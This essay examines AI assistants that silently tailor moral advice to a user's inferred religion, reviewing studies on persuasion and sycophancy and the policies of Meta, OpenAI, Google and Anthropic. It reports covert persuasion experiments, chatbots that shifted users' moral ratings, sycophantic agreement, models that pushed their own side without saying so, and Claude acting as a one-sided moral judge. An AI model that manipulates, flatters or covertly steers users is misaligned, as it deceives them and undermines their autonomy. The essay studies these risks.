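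The patient predictor could estimate whether someone would want relatives to decide. But the family's role would then depend on the patient's preference, and some families believe they have a claim of their own. Earp and colleagues note that many legal systems reject such a claim. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. That finding isn't decisive for someone who values the family's role for reasons other than accuracy.

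Ahmad suggests that systems in Muslim settings should encode values such as consultation. This would correct a bias towards individual choice, but it could also impose consultation on a Muslim patient who wanted to decide alone. The patient's stated wish would again be a better guide than the fact that they are Muslim.

### What consent settles

People would choose to use iSAGE and would select the data it learns from. This answers much of the complaint against silent tailoring, because users would know that the system infers their values and could see its reasons. Earp and colleagues likewise want patients to decide in advance whether to have a predictor and what data it may use. For patients who never agreed, they list several options, including asking relatives for permission and using only public information, without choosing one.

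Users can agree to share their data without agreeing to everything a model may infer from it. Giubilini and colleagues mention that iSAGE might reveal to users something unexpected about their sexual orientation. It might also suggest that a minister has stopped believing in God. Alex's inbox also contains her parents' letters and perhaps a friend's confession of doubt, and neither the parents nor the friend agreed to have their messages used.

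Users who consent to the model also can't be sure who will use it later. A controlling husband could ask it which argument would keep his wife from leaving their church, and a government could use it to look for apostates. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or misdirect them. Such a system could have considerable influence. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a British trial with 2,302 participants, found that 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o later reported following its advice, and that they followed it more often when GPT-4o had detailed information about them.

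Giubilini and colleagues propose keeping the model on the user's device, which would protect it from the company that made it but not from anyone with the password. The user could also delete the model, though any copies would remain.

Ordinary assistants usually have much weaker permission than iSAGE would. A user who asks for a month of meal plans has agreed to receive recipes and perhaps let the product remember the request. She hasn't chosen a moral adviser, selected the evidence about her values or had a chance to reject the resulting description. Whether accepting the product's terms counts as consent under privacy law is a separate question.

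## Experiments on persuasion and flattery matched to a user's beliefs

Tailoring advice without clear consent is more worrying if knowing users' worldviews gives an assistant power over them. The assistant could use that knowledge to persuade users of conclusions they would otherwise resist, or to flatter them by agreeing with what they already think. Researchers have studied both, but mostly with political opinions and very rarely with religious beliefs.

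### Arguing from the audience's values

People tend to defend a position with the values that led them to it. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied moral reframing, in which a speaker argues for the same position from the audience's values instead. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* summarizes early findings. Liberals supported conservative policies more after reading arguments that appealed to liberal concerns, but arguments that appealed to conservative concerns did not move them. Likewise, conservatives supported liberal policies more only when the arguments appealed to conservative concerns.

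The usual argument for wearing a mask during the COVID-19 pandemic was that masks slow the virus and protect vulnerable people. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes choosing loyalty to America and personal liberty as values that might appeal more to American conservatives. A message that makes the same request but appeals to those values instead might read: "Americans protect each other when the country is in trouble. Wear a mask, and help keep our businesses open and our lives free."

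An assistant could use the same kind of reframing to recommend a care home to users with different beliefs. It could tell a user it thinks is Muslim that honouring a father means getting him the best nursing available, and tell a user it thinks is secular that nobody has to give up their own life to be a good child.

Moral reframing doesn't always work. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, a critique of this research, describes a study that used one-sentence arguments appealing to each of the five moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory. Liberals were open to liberal positions even when the argument appealed to concerns they supposedly care little about, such as loyalty and authority. This suggests that matching the argument to the audience wasn't what persuaded them. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, messages about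 care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees, but didn't change their views on refugee numbers or policy, or what they did for refugees.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates involving 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was told to use these details to argue more persuasively. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

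When GPT-4 had the personal data, participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such data. At those odds, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in about 64% (1.81/2.81) of the cases where one opponent did better than the other. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents gained no clear advantage from the data.

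The study originally reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. That result came from a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in *Author Correction*. The corrected odds of persuasion were 49% higher with the data, but the margin of error runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment can't show whether personal data helped GPT-4, though it gives some reason to think so.

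Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage for written messages. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO and renewable energy. Some messages used the reader's real demographic and political attributes, some used false ones, and some were the same for everyone. Averaged over the four issues, and compared with a control group, the messages moved opinion by:

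| Message | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 points |
| Not tailored | 6.20 points |

The difference between accurate tailoring and no tailoring was not statistically significant, and messages that used nine attributes did no better than those that used one. The effect of tailoring also did not differ significantly by religious affiliation.

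Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced each group to its most common opinion, making its tailored messages seem stereotyped to readers. If so, an assistant with months of a user's conversations might do much better than one with a few labels. The experiment can't rule this out. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts say they never concluded that personalisation is ineffective, and they expect future experiments to find advantages. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also report that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

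The results are better for messages matched to personality. After four studies of political advertisements, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned that AI could infer people's personalities and target their vulnerabilities on a large scale. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that such advertisements remained more persuasive even when a pop-up told people about the targeting. This suggests that telling users about religious tailoring may not be enough to protect them.

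### The volume of information

A chatbot doesn't need to know much about people to persuade them. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information changed attitudes the most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

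The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

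Appealing to values didn't seem to help the human persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose and reported their own approaches, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with randomly assigned approaches would provide.

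False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. So when an assistant gives moral advice, its choice of facts matters at least as much as its choice of moral language. If it thinks a user is devout and therefore lists many problems with care homes and few with care at home, that selection may account for most of the persuasive effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

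Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a subject that the researchers have chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After a month of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 participants entered the main experiment. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

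The covert arguments changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the argument. But participants whose conversations offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

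The gap would probably shrink over time. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, and such effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically after ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The experiment is reassuring about companies that might slip propaganda into conversations about recipes, but less so about moral advice. A user who asks whether to move her father into a care home has already raised the subject, so the assistant's whole answer can argue for one side. In that respect, silently tailoring the substance of advice is closer to the 21-point conversation, although the user doesn't know that the assistant is arguing for anything.

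The experiments also differ in what the persuader had to work with:

| Experiment | Information about the person | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and political affiliation | Possibly, but the result was not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political attributes | No clear benefit |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Whatever came up in conversation | Not tested |
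| Velez and colleagues | The person's earlier view of the policy, used to choose which side to argue | Not tested |

None of these experiments tested an AI system that had detailed information about a person's religious or moral beliefs. Studies of moral reframing came closer, but they generally matched messages to political groups, so they provide little evidence about an individual's conscience. No experiment has yet established whether knowing a user's religion makes an assistant more persuasive.

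### When users ask what is right

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published an early experiment on moral advice, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent but still affected people's moral judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how long such effects last. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read about eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their rating for four of the acts, and chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs for the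 other four.

As instructed, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

| Direction of argument | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Towards strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Only 47 people completed the follow-up, and the results for strictness come from 26 of them, because the others had given no rating below 5. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change after the first day was not statistically significant.

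The design also makes the result hard to interpret. People who give a very high or low rating often give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so this drift would look like persuasion. Ratings of the four comparison acts stayed stable, but they averaged about 5.5, so high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis excluded this explanation. Even so, the experiment is too small to settle the matter. It also measured only opinions about particular acts that most people find moderately wrong, such as a manager's favouritism, so it doesn't show that a chatbot can change someone's broader moral commitments.

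Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is possible, but people can also like someone they know is arguing with them.

Ordinary assistants can push users towards a moral position without being told to persuade. *Advising or Convincing?* tested six models on 220 contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas. The researchers made each model choose a side. They then posed as two users asking for help with the same question, one leaning towards the model's side and one away from it. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the tested model's side.

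If the two scores are *a* and *b*, the model's own influence is (*a* + *b*)/2 and the user's influence is (*a* − *b*)/2. Three simple cases show what this measures:

| Reply to a user who agrees with the model (*a*) | Reply to a user who disagrees (*b*) | Model's influence | User's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both users get the model's opinion. In the second, each user gets their own opinion back. In the third, the model takes no side.

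All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy. A good adviser would sometimes do this too, as when Claude Sonnet 5 argued against an executive's inclination to use a competitor's confidential information. But users often couldn't tell that the model favoured a side. When they asked for help thinking a question through, 85% of the replies that criticised their position never said that the model held a view. The models could argue well for either side when asked to, so their one-sidedness did not come from a lack of ability.

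The study shows that an assistant can steer people without tailoring its answers to their beliefs, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many users would change their minds. A policy against religious tailoring wouldn't prevent this steering, which might most affect believers whose traditions conflict with the model's answers.

### Telling believers what they want to hear

An assistant can also fail through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) by putting a short biography of an imaginary user before a question. The model's answers tended to match the politics the biography suggested, whether conservative or liberal. The models in that study are long out of date, but the test is still useful because it shows that a few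 clues about the user can be enough to change what a model presents as its own view, even when the user states no opinion on the question.

Training can encourage flattery because developers use people's ratings of answers to teach models which answers are better, and people often like to hear that they are right. Current models differ in how far they go along with the user. On public policy, *Advising or Convincing?* found that three of the six models tested mostly followed the user's position, xAI's Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position, and the other two usually reached no verdict.

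With religious users, sycophancy is easy to mistake for respect. Suppose the user in the care-home case is Muslim and already wants to keep their father at home. An assistant could tell them that Islam requires it. If they wanted to move him, it could tell them that Islam permits it, because a good care home would honour him too. Muslims make both arguments, so neither reply would have to include a false statement. But the assistant would be using the user's faith to approve a decision they had already made, while many believers expect their faith to challenge their wishes, as a good imam sometimes would.

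An assistant is sycophantic when it changes its assessment of an argument or a decision to please the user. Leaving pork out of a recipe isn't sycophantic, because the assistant isn't judging whether the user is right to avoid it.

Memory could make sycophancy worse, because it gives a model more clues about what a user would like to hear. Hu and colleagues listed agreement at the expense of accuracy as one way memory can make an assistant's answers worse. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked for advice daily for five days. Some used an ordinary model, some used one that drew on previous conversations, and some used one that drew on a survey they had completed beforehand. People with the personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. This is evidence that personalisation affects users' habits, but not that the personalised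 models flattered them more.

Flattery may also affect how people treat others. *Advising or Convincing?* cites research in *Science* in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the system. It also cites a study in which warnings changed people's opinion of a sycophantic model but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Someone who asks whether to forgive a brother might therefore end up more certain they were right and less willing to call him.

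### The assistant as moral judge

Flattery and deference can occur in the same conversation. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or act against those values. They rated the risk to moral judgement as severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to the assistant, which happened in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. All three risks were more common when people discussed their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate level of any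 of these risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In the worst cases, Claude acted as a moral judge over dozens or hundreds of messages. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared users right or wrong, and told them to end relationships. Users rarely pushed back. Claude had usually heard only one side, so a confident verdict on a husband or sister flattered the user and was unfair to someone who couldn't reply.

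Users gave more approval than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk. Any company that trains its models on user ratings can therefore reward the behaviour it is trying to prevent. A devout user might likewise approve of an assistant that pronounces on sin in the language of her church, but her approval wouldn't show that the advice was good for her.

The researchers found no case in which a user clearly adopted a moral judgement that went against their own values. But they could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people may take years to realise that they have adopted someone else's standards. Some users did regret sending messages that Claude had written for them, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

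The researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself. A Catholic who defers to her Church may be acting in line with her values. Giving an assistant the same trust is a problem because the assistant has no standing in her tradition, and its summary of Church teaching may be wrong or slanted towards what she hoped to hear.

### Influence and manipulation

Advice has to influence people to be useful, so influence alone can't be the objection to tailoring it. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The difference between manipulation and other influence also matters in law, since Europe bans some manipulative uses of AI. But it is hard to measure, because a changed opinion looks the same whether a good reason or a trick produced it.

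Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing AI's influence on opinions with that of deliberative polling, which many people already regard as fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives opinions on a set of policies, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then gives opinions again. If conversations with a model change opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some evidence that the model's influence is legitimate. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right.

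The researchers took 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, climate and chatbots from four earlier polls. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models. About three quarters discussed the policies, and the rest talked about travel. On average, discussing a policy with a model moved opinions in a similar direction to the polls, while talking about travel didn't.

But deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points in the polls, while the gap didn't change significantly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy might explain the difference, because a chatbot may agree with a user where a fellow citizen would object.

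The researchers acknowledge limits to this comparison. A model could mislead people and still move them in the same direction as deliberation, or it could be right where the deliberators were wrong. The idea that open discussion among equals makes influence legitimate comes from Western liberal democracy, and Confucian or communitarian thinkers might choose another standard. The comparison also can't be made for private moral questions, because no poll can show which way a user's opinion about their own father should move.

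The process behind the polls is more useful for moral advice than their results. Participants hear reasons they can examine, meet people who disagree, and know who is trying to persuade them. An assistant can offer much of this to someone deciding about a care home. It can give a Muslim user arguments for each side from their own tradition, which the user can then discuss with an imam or a sister.

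Moral reframing can pass this test too. If the assistant tells a Muslim user that a good care home might honour their father, it gives them a reason they can weigh. The same sentence would be manipulative if the assistant had picked the care home for another reason, such as an advertiser's payment, and then cited only the parts of the user's faith that would overcome their reluctance. An honest adviser starts with the user's values and works out what they support, taking into account any that point the other way.

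Users cannot tell these two advisers apart if the tailoring is silent. Telling users that the assistant chose an argument because of their religion may not cancel the argument's effect, as the studies of warnings suggest, but it gives them a reason to ask what the assistant would have told someone else.

Outsiders can check for some kinds of covert influence. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a statistical test that compares a model's answers to the same questions at different times. In trials on models given hidden religious instructions, such as to be a Christian who believes in the truth of the Bible, the test was right at least 95% of the time. It works because those instructions affect the answers everyone receives. But an auditor who asked about care homes from a new account would not see advice that depended on one user's meal plans.

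## The rules Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set

Outsiders can't see most tailored advice, so users depend heavily on the rules companies set for their own products. These rules may restrict what an assistant infers, what it remembers, how it tailors its answers, or how the company uses conversations to sell advertising. A company can restrict one of these without restricting the others.

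### Meta's promise about ads

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and more than a billion people a month use its assistant, Meta AI. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used their conversations with it to personalise the posts, videos and ads they see on its platforms. Meta's announcement (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

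Meta uses people's conversations to choose which ads to show them, but it promised not to use conversations about certain subjects, including religious views, philosophical beliefs, health and politics.

The exception doesn't cover posts, videos or groups. If a user tells Meta AI that she is losing her faith, Meta has promised not to show her ads on that subject, but it hasn't ruled out recommending a group for people who are leaving her church. If her husband saw that recommendation on her phone, it could harm her more than an ad for a book would.

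Much also depends on what counts as a conversation about religion. A request for a month of meals to eat before dawn and after sunset is, on its face, about food. Meta could treat fasting recipes as an interest, like hiking, and show the user ads for a halal grocer. It has relied on a similar distinction before. Until January 2022, it let advertisers target people by their interest in subjects such as "Catholic Church" or "Jewish holidays". When Meta announced the end of those options, it maintained that they reflected how people interacted with content, not their personal attributes, though the difference hardly mattered to an advertiser trying to reach Catholics.

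Users can adjust their feeds and ad preferences, but Meta launched the change without a setting to keep conversations with the assistant out of personalisation. People could avoid it only by not using Meta AI. Even then, others can tell the assistant about them, and Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers that information too. A woman who asks how to talk to her brother about his return to Orthodox Judaism is giving Meta information about his religion.

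Meta introduced the change in "most regions", so a request for fasting recipes could affect someone's feed in some places but not others. Meta didn't name the regions it left out, but news reports at the time identified them as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Part of the reason may be that European law protects data that reveals religious beliefs more strictly than other personal data.

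Meta's promise about ads also doesn't stop it from tailoring the assistant's answers. According to Naidu, the revised policy lets Facebook use information from across its products to personalise its AI features. If the user in the care-home case followed a mosque's page, Meta AI could list paid help at home first without breaking the promise about ads.

### A prayer app and a data broker

Religious information can also spread further than the company that collected it intended. Muslim Pro, an app with tens of millions of downloads, uses people's location to give them prayer times and the direction of Mecca. In November 2020, Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the app was sending location data to a broker called X-Mode. X-Mode sold location data to defence contractors and, through them, to the US military.

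Muslim Pro denied selling its users' personal data to the military and announced it was ending its relationships with X-Mode and its other data partners. The denial is consistent with Cox's report, because the app dealt only with the broker. But it would have done little to reassure users, who could not know where the broker sent their data.

Nobody in this chain needed a model to infer anyone's religion. A phone's coordinates reveal little about its owner's beliefs, but if they come from an app called Muslim Pro, the owner is very probably Muslim. A promise like Meta's wouldn't have prevented the transfer, because it restricts which topics a company uses for ads, not where it sends the data.

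The case clearly breaches contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's standard that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Users gave the app their location to help them pray, but contractors could buy it. An assistant might commit a smaller breach if it used a request for recipes to shape advice about a user's father, even if the information never left the company.

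### How OpenAI wants its models to use memory

OpenAI has adopted contextual integrity as a standard for its models. The Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026, describes how they should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

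A new part of the Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers memory, earlier conversations and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, sets out its main rules. A model should not use information about a user "merely because it is available". It should consider whether the information is out of date, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience, and it should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. It must also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.

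These rules come closer than Meta's to addressing assistants that tailor advice to a user's religion without saying so. In the care-home case, the user's religion is both unclear and sensitive, so the assistant should either ask about it or tell the user that it is tailoring its advice.

But OpenAI hasn't banned silent tailoring in general. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, summarises the same guidance as telling the model to use what it knows "silently or naturally" when possible. That makes sense for nachos, where a remark about Ramadan would be tiresome. But the protection then depends on the model recognising that a guess is sensitive, which is harder when the evidence is a request for recipes.

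The Spec illustrates contextual integrity with a user who once told the model she was pregnant. If she later asks for help with a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and this is arguably one of them, since few people would defend telling her colleagues. It is harder to decide whether the model should take the pregnancy into account when she asks in private whether to accept a job abroad.

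日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Placing the order immediately would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would apply it too strictly. The assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. It could do the same for someone who once asked for help keeping kosher and now wants a table at a seafood restaurant. But in both cases the user stated the commitment. It would be much more intrusive for an assistant to ask about a lapse from a religion it had only guessed.

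OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. If users ask how the model used their information, the model should answer fully and accurately. This may be difficult because the model usually has no record of its inferences to consult.

### What a guess about religion may override

OpenAI ranks its models' instructions by authority, and the two lowest ranks matter most for tailoring. A model can depart from a "guideline" when the context suggests that it should, but from a "user-level" rule only when someone explicitly tells it to. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI classes tone and style as guidelines but truthfulness and objectivity as user-level rules, explaining that a model's objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

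This comes close to the distinction between framing and substance. A user's request for fasting recipes could affect the tone of advice about care homes, but couldn't justify a slanted account of them. The user could still ask for advice from an Islamic point of view, and would then know that the advice had been tailored.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly limits personalisation in ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products, where it "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Mowshowitz reports that this group of commitments did not change in October 2026. OpenAI encourages but does not require other businesses that build on its models to follow the limit. A bank or a church could therefore run a chatbot on the same model with looser rules, and its users might not know.

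The limit also does not rule out tailoring a recommendation. An assistant could describe care homes fairly and still recommend paid help at home because it thinks the user is Muslim. The 2025 version told models to consider a user's history when working out what the user wants, so a model might treat its guess about the user's religion as part of understanding the request.

The October version makes that harder to justify. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model may raise considerations the user might care about on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. By this standard, the assistant could point out that some families see care at home as a religious duty, but could not assume this user does.

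OpenAI's rules offer less guidance on when to mention religion to someone who hasn't brought it up. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told models to assume that users have the goals of an "average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid unnecessary questions. This works for a request to fix a spreadsheet but not for a question that reasonable people of different faiths answer differently. OpenAI also warned models in that version not to avoid topics in ways that could, at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. Critics who think assistants leave religion out of moral advice could cite that warning.

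On sycophancy, the 2025 version compared a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who doesn't say yes to everything but respects the user's final decision. An assistant that told every Muslim user that Islam supported whatever they had already decided would not meet this standard. OpenAI also prohibited using its models for targeted manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Unlike the limit on personalisation, this prohibition applies to every business that uses the models. It would cover a campaign that used people's religion to mislead them, but probably not an honest guess about a user's religion that made advice worse.

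### Memory and advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and names memory as one of the features outside it. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. That policy would seem to cover a note that the user is Muslim, though OpenAI's example did not mention religion. It might not cover a note that the user wanted meals for before dawn and after sunset, which could also suggest the user's religion. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past conversations that it never turned into saved notes, so it may have evidence of a user's religion even if the saved notes don't mention it.

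OpenAI's privacy policy has a similar gap. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's statement that it doesn't process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about a consumer. Taken literally, this stops OpenAI from using a user's stated religion to infer her politics, for example, but doesn't clearly stop a model from inferring her religion from ordinary data, such as recipes.

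OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers or share their conversations with advertisers, and that users could turn off ad personalisation. It also said that ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Religion was not among its examples, and even if religion is treated as sensitive, a conversation about fasting recipes might not count as religious.

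The promise to keep ads out of answers matters more for moral advice, because it means a care home can't pay to be recommended. The Model Spec supports the promise by barring the model from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid subscription, and the model is supposed to explain that the free plan may be enough.

### Google's promise about assumptions

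Google comes closest to restricting inference itself. In January 2026, it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its assistant, Gemini, draw on a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google said Gemini aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data, such as health, but will discuss it if the user asks.

For the care-home user, this would probably mean that Gemini shouldn't bring up their religion just because of a few emails about Eid. But "aims to" only describes a goal, and users can't easily tell whether Gemini avoided an assumption or made one without mentioning it.

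Google gives the example that Gemini might find hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and conclude that he loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son, who plays. Gemini could similarly conclude that a user is religious from hundreds of photos taken inside a church, when he may go because his daughter sings in the choir. Google's remedy is for the user to correct Gemini, but he can do that only if the answer reveals the mistake. A suggestion for a golfing holiday would reveal it, but if Gemini advised him to forgive an unfaithful wife, he might not realize that the advice assumed he was religious.

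Google also promises in its privacy policy not to personalise ads based on sensitive categories, including religion. This is broader than Meta's promise, which covers only conversations about the listed topics. Neither promise makes clear whether an interest in halal food counts as religion.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies less on specific rules than OpenAI does. In January 2026, it published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character and values it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. In it, the company says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. It acknowledges that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate, and it favours clear rules where mistakes would be especially serious.

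The constitution says Claude should be even-handed, like a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across deep moral and political divides. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinion on the most divisive ones. It should be able to make the case for a position in terms that its supporters would recognise, which would help a Catholic who wanted to understand her Church's view of divorce. The constitution specifically allows Claude to explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it.

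Anthropic also aims for Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to avoid flattery. But its researchers found that Claude sometimes acted as a moral judge in conversations from December 2025, the month before Anthropic published the constitution.

The standard for manipulation in Anthropic's constitution is the part most relevant to tailoring advice without telling the user. Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and it should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

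The test is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing why it tailored its advice. Leaving pork off a list of nacho toppings passes easily, since "I left out pork because you mentioned fasting for Ramadan" is harmless to admit. "I put the care home last because you once asked for recipes" is much more awkward. But the test doesn't require Claude to disclose anything, so a model that saw nothing wrong with its guess about the user's religion would pass and could stay silent.

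Many of the constitution's values, such as personal privacy and self-determination, focus on the individual, so advice based on them may not suit users who believe that families should decide together.

Claude's memory includes a written summary that users can read and edit. They can also turn memory off or hold a conversation that doesn't add to it. The summary helps users find a mistaken note about their religion, though not a mistaken inference. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, which removes one reason to collect information about users' beliefs.

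### What an outsider could check

Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. The same is true of the other companies' published rules, but some of the promises are much easier to test than others.

| Promise | What it mainly restricts | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: no ads based on conversations about religion | Advertising | Open similar new accounts, discuss religion on half of them and compare the ads |
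| OpenAI: state a sensitive assumption or ask about it | Tailoring | Plant an ambiguous clue and see whether the answer mentions it |
| OpenAI: don't remember sensitive facts unless asked | Memory | Mention a religion in passing, then read the saved notes |
| Google: avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data | Inference | Look for assumptions in the answers, though unspoken ones won't show |
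| Anthropic: no influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing | Manipulation | Ask Claude about its reasons, though its account may be wrong |

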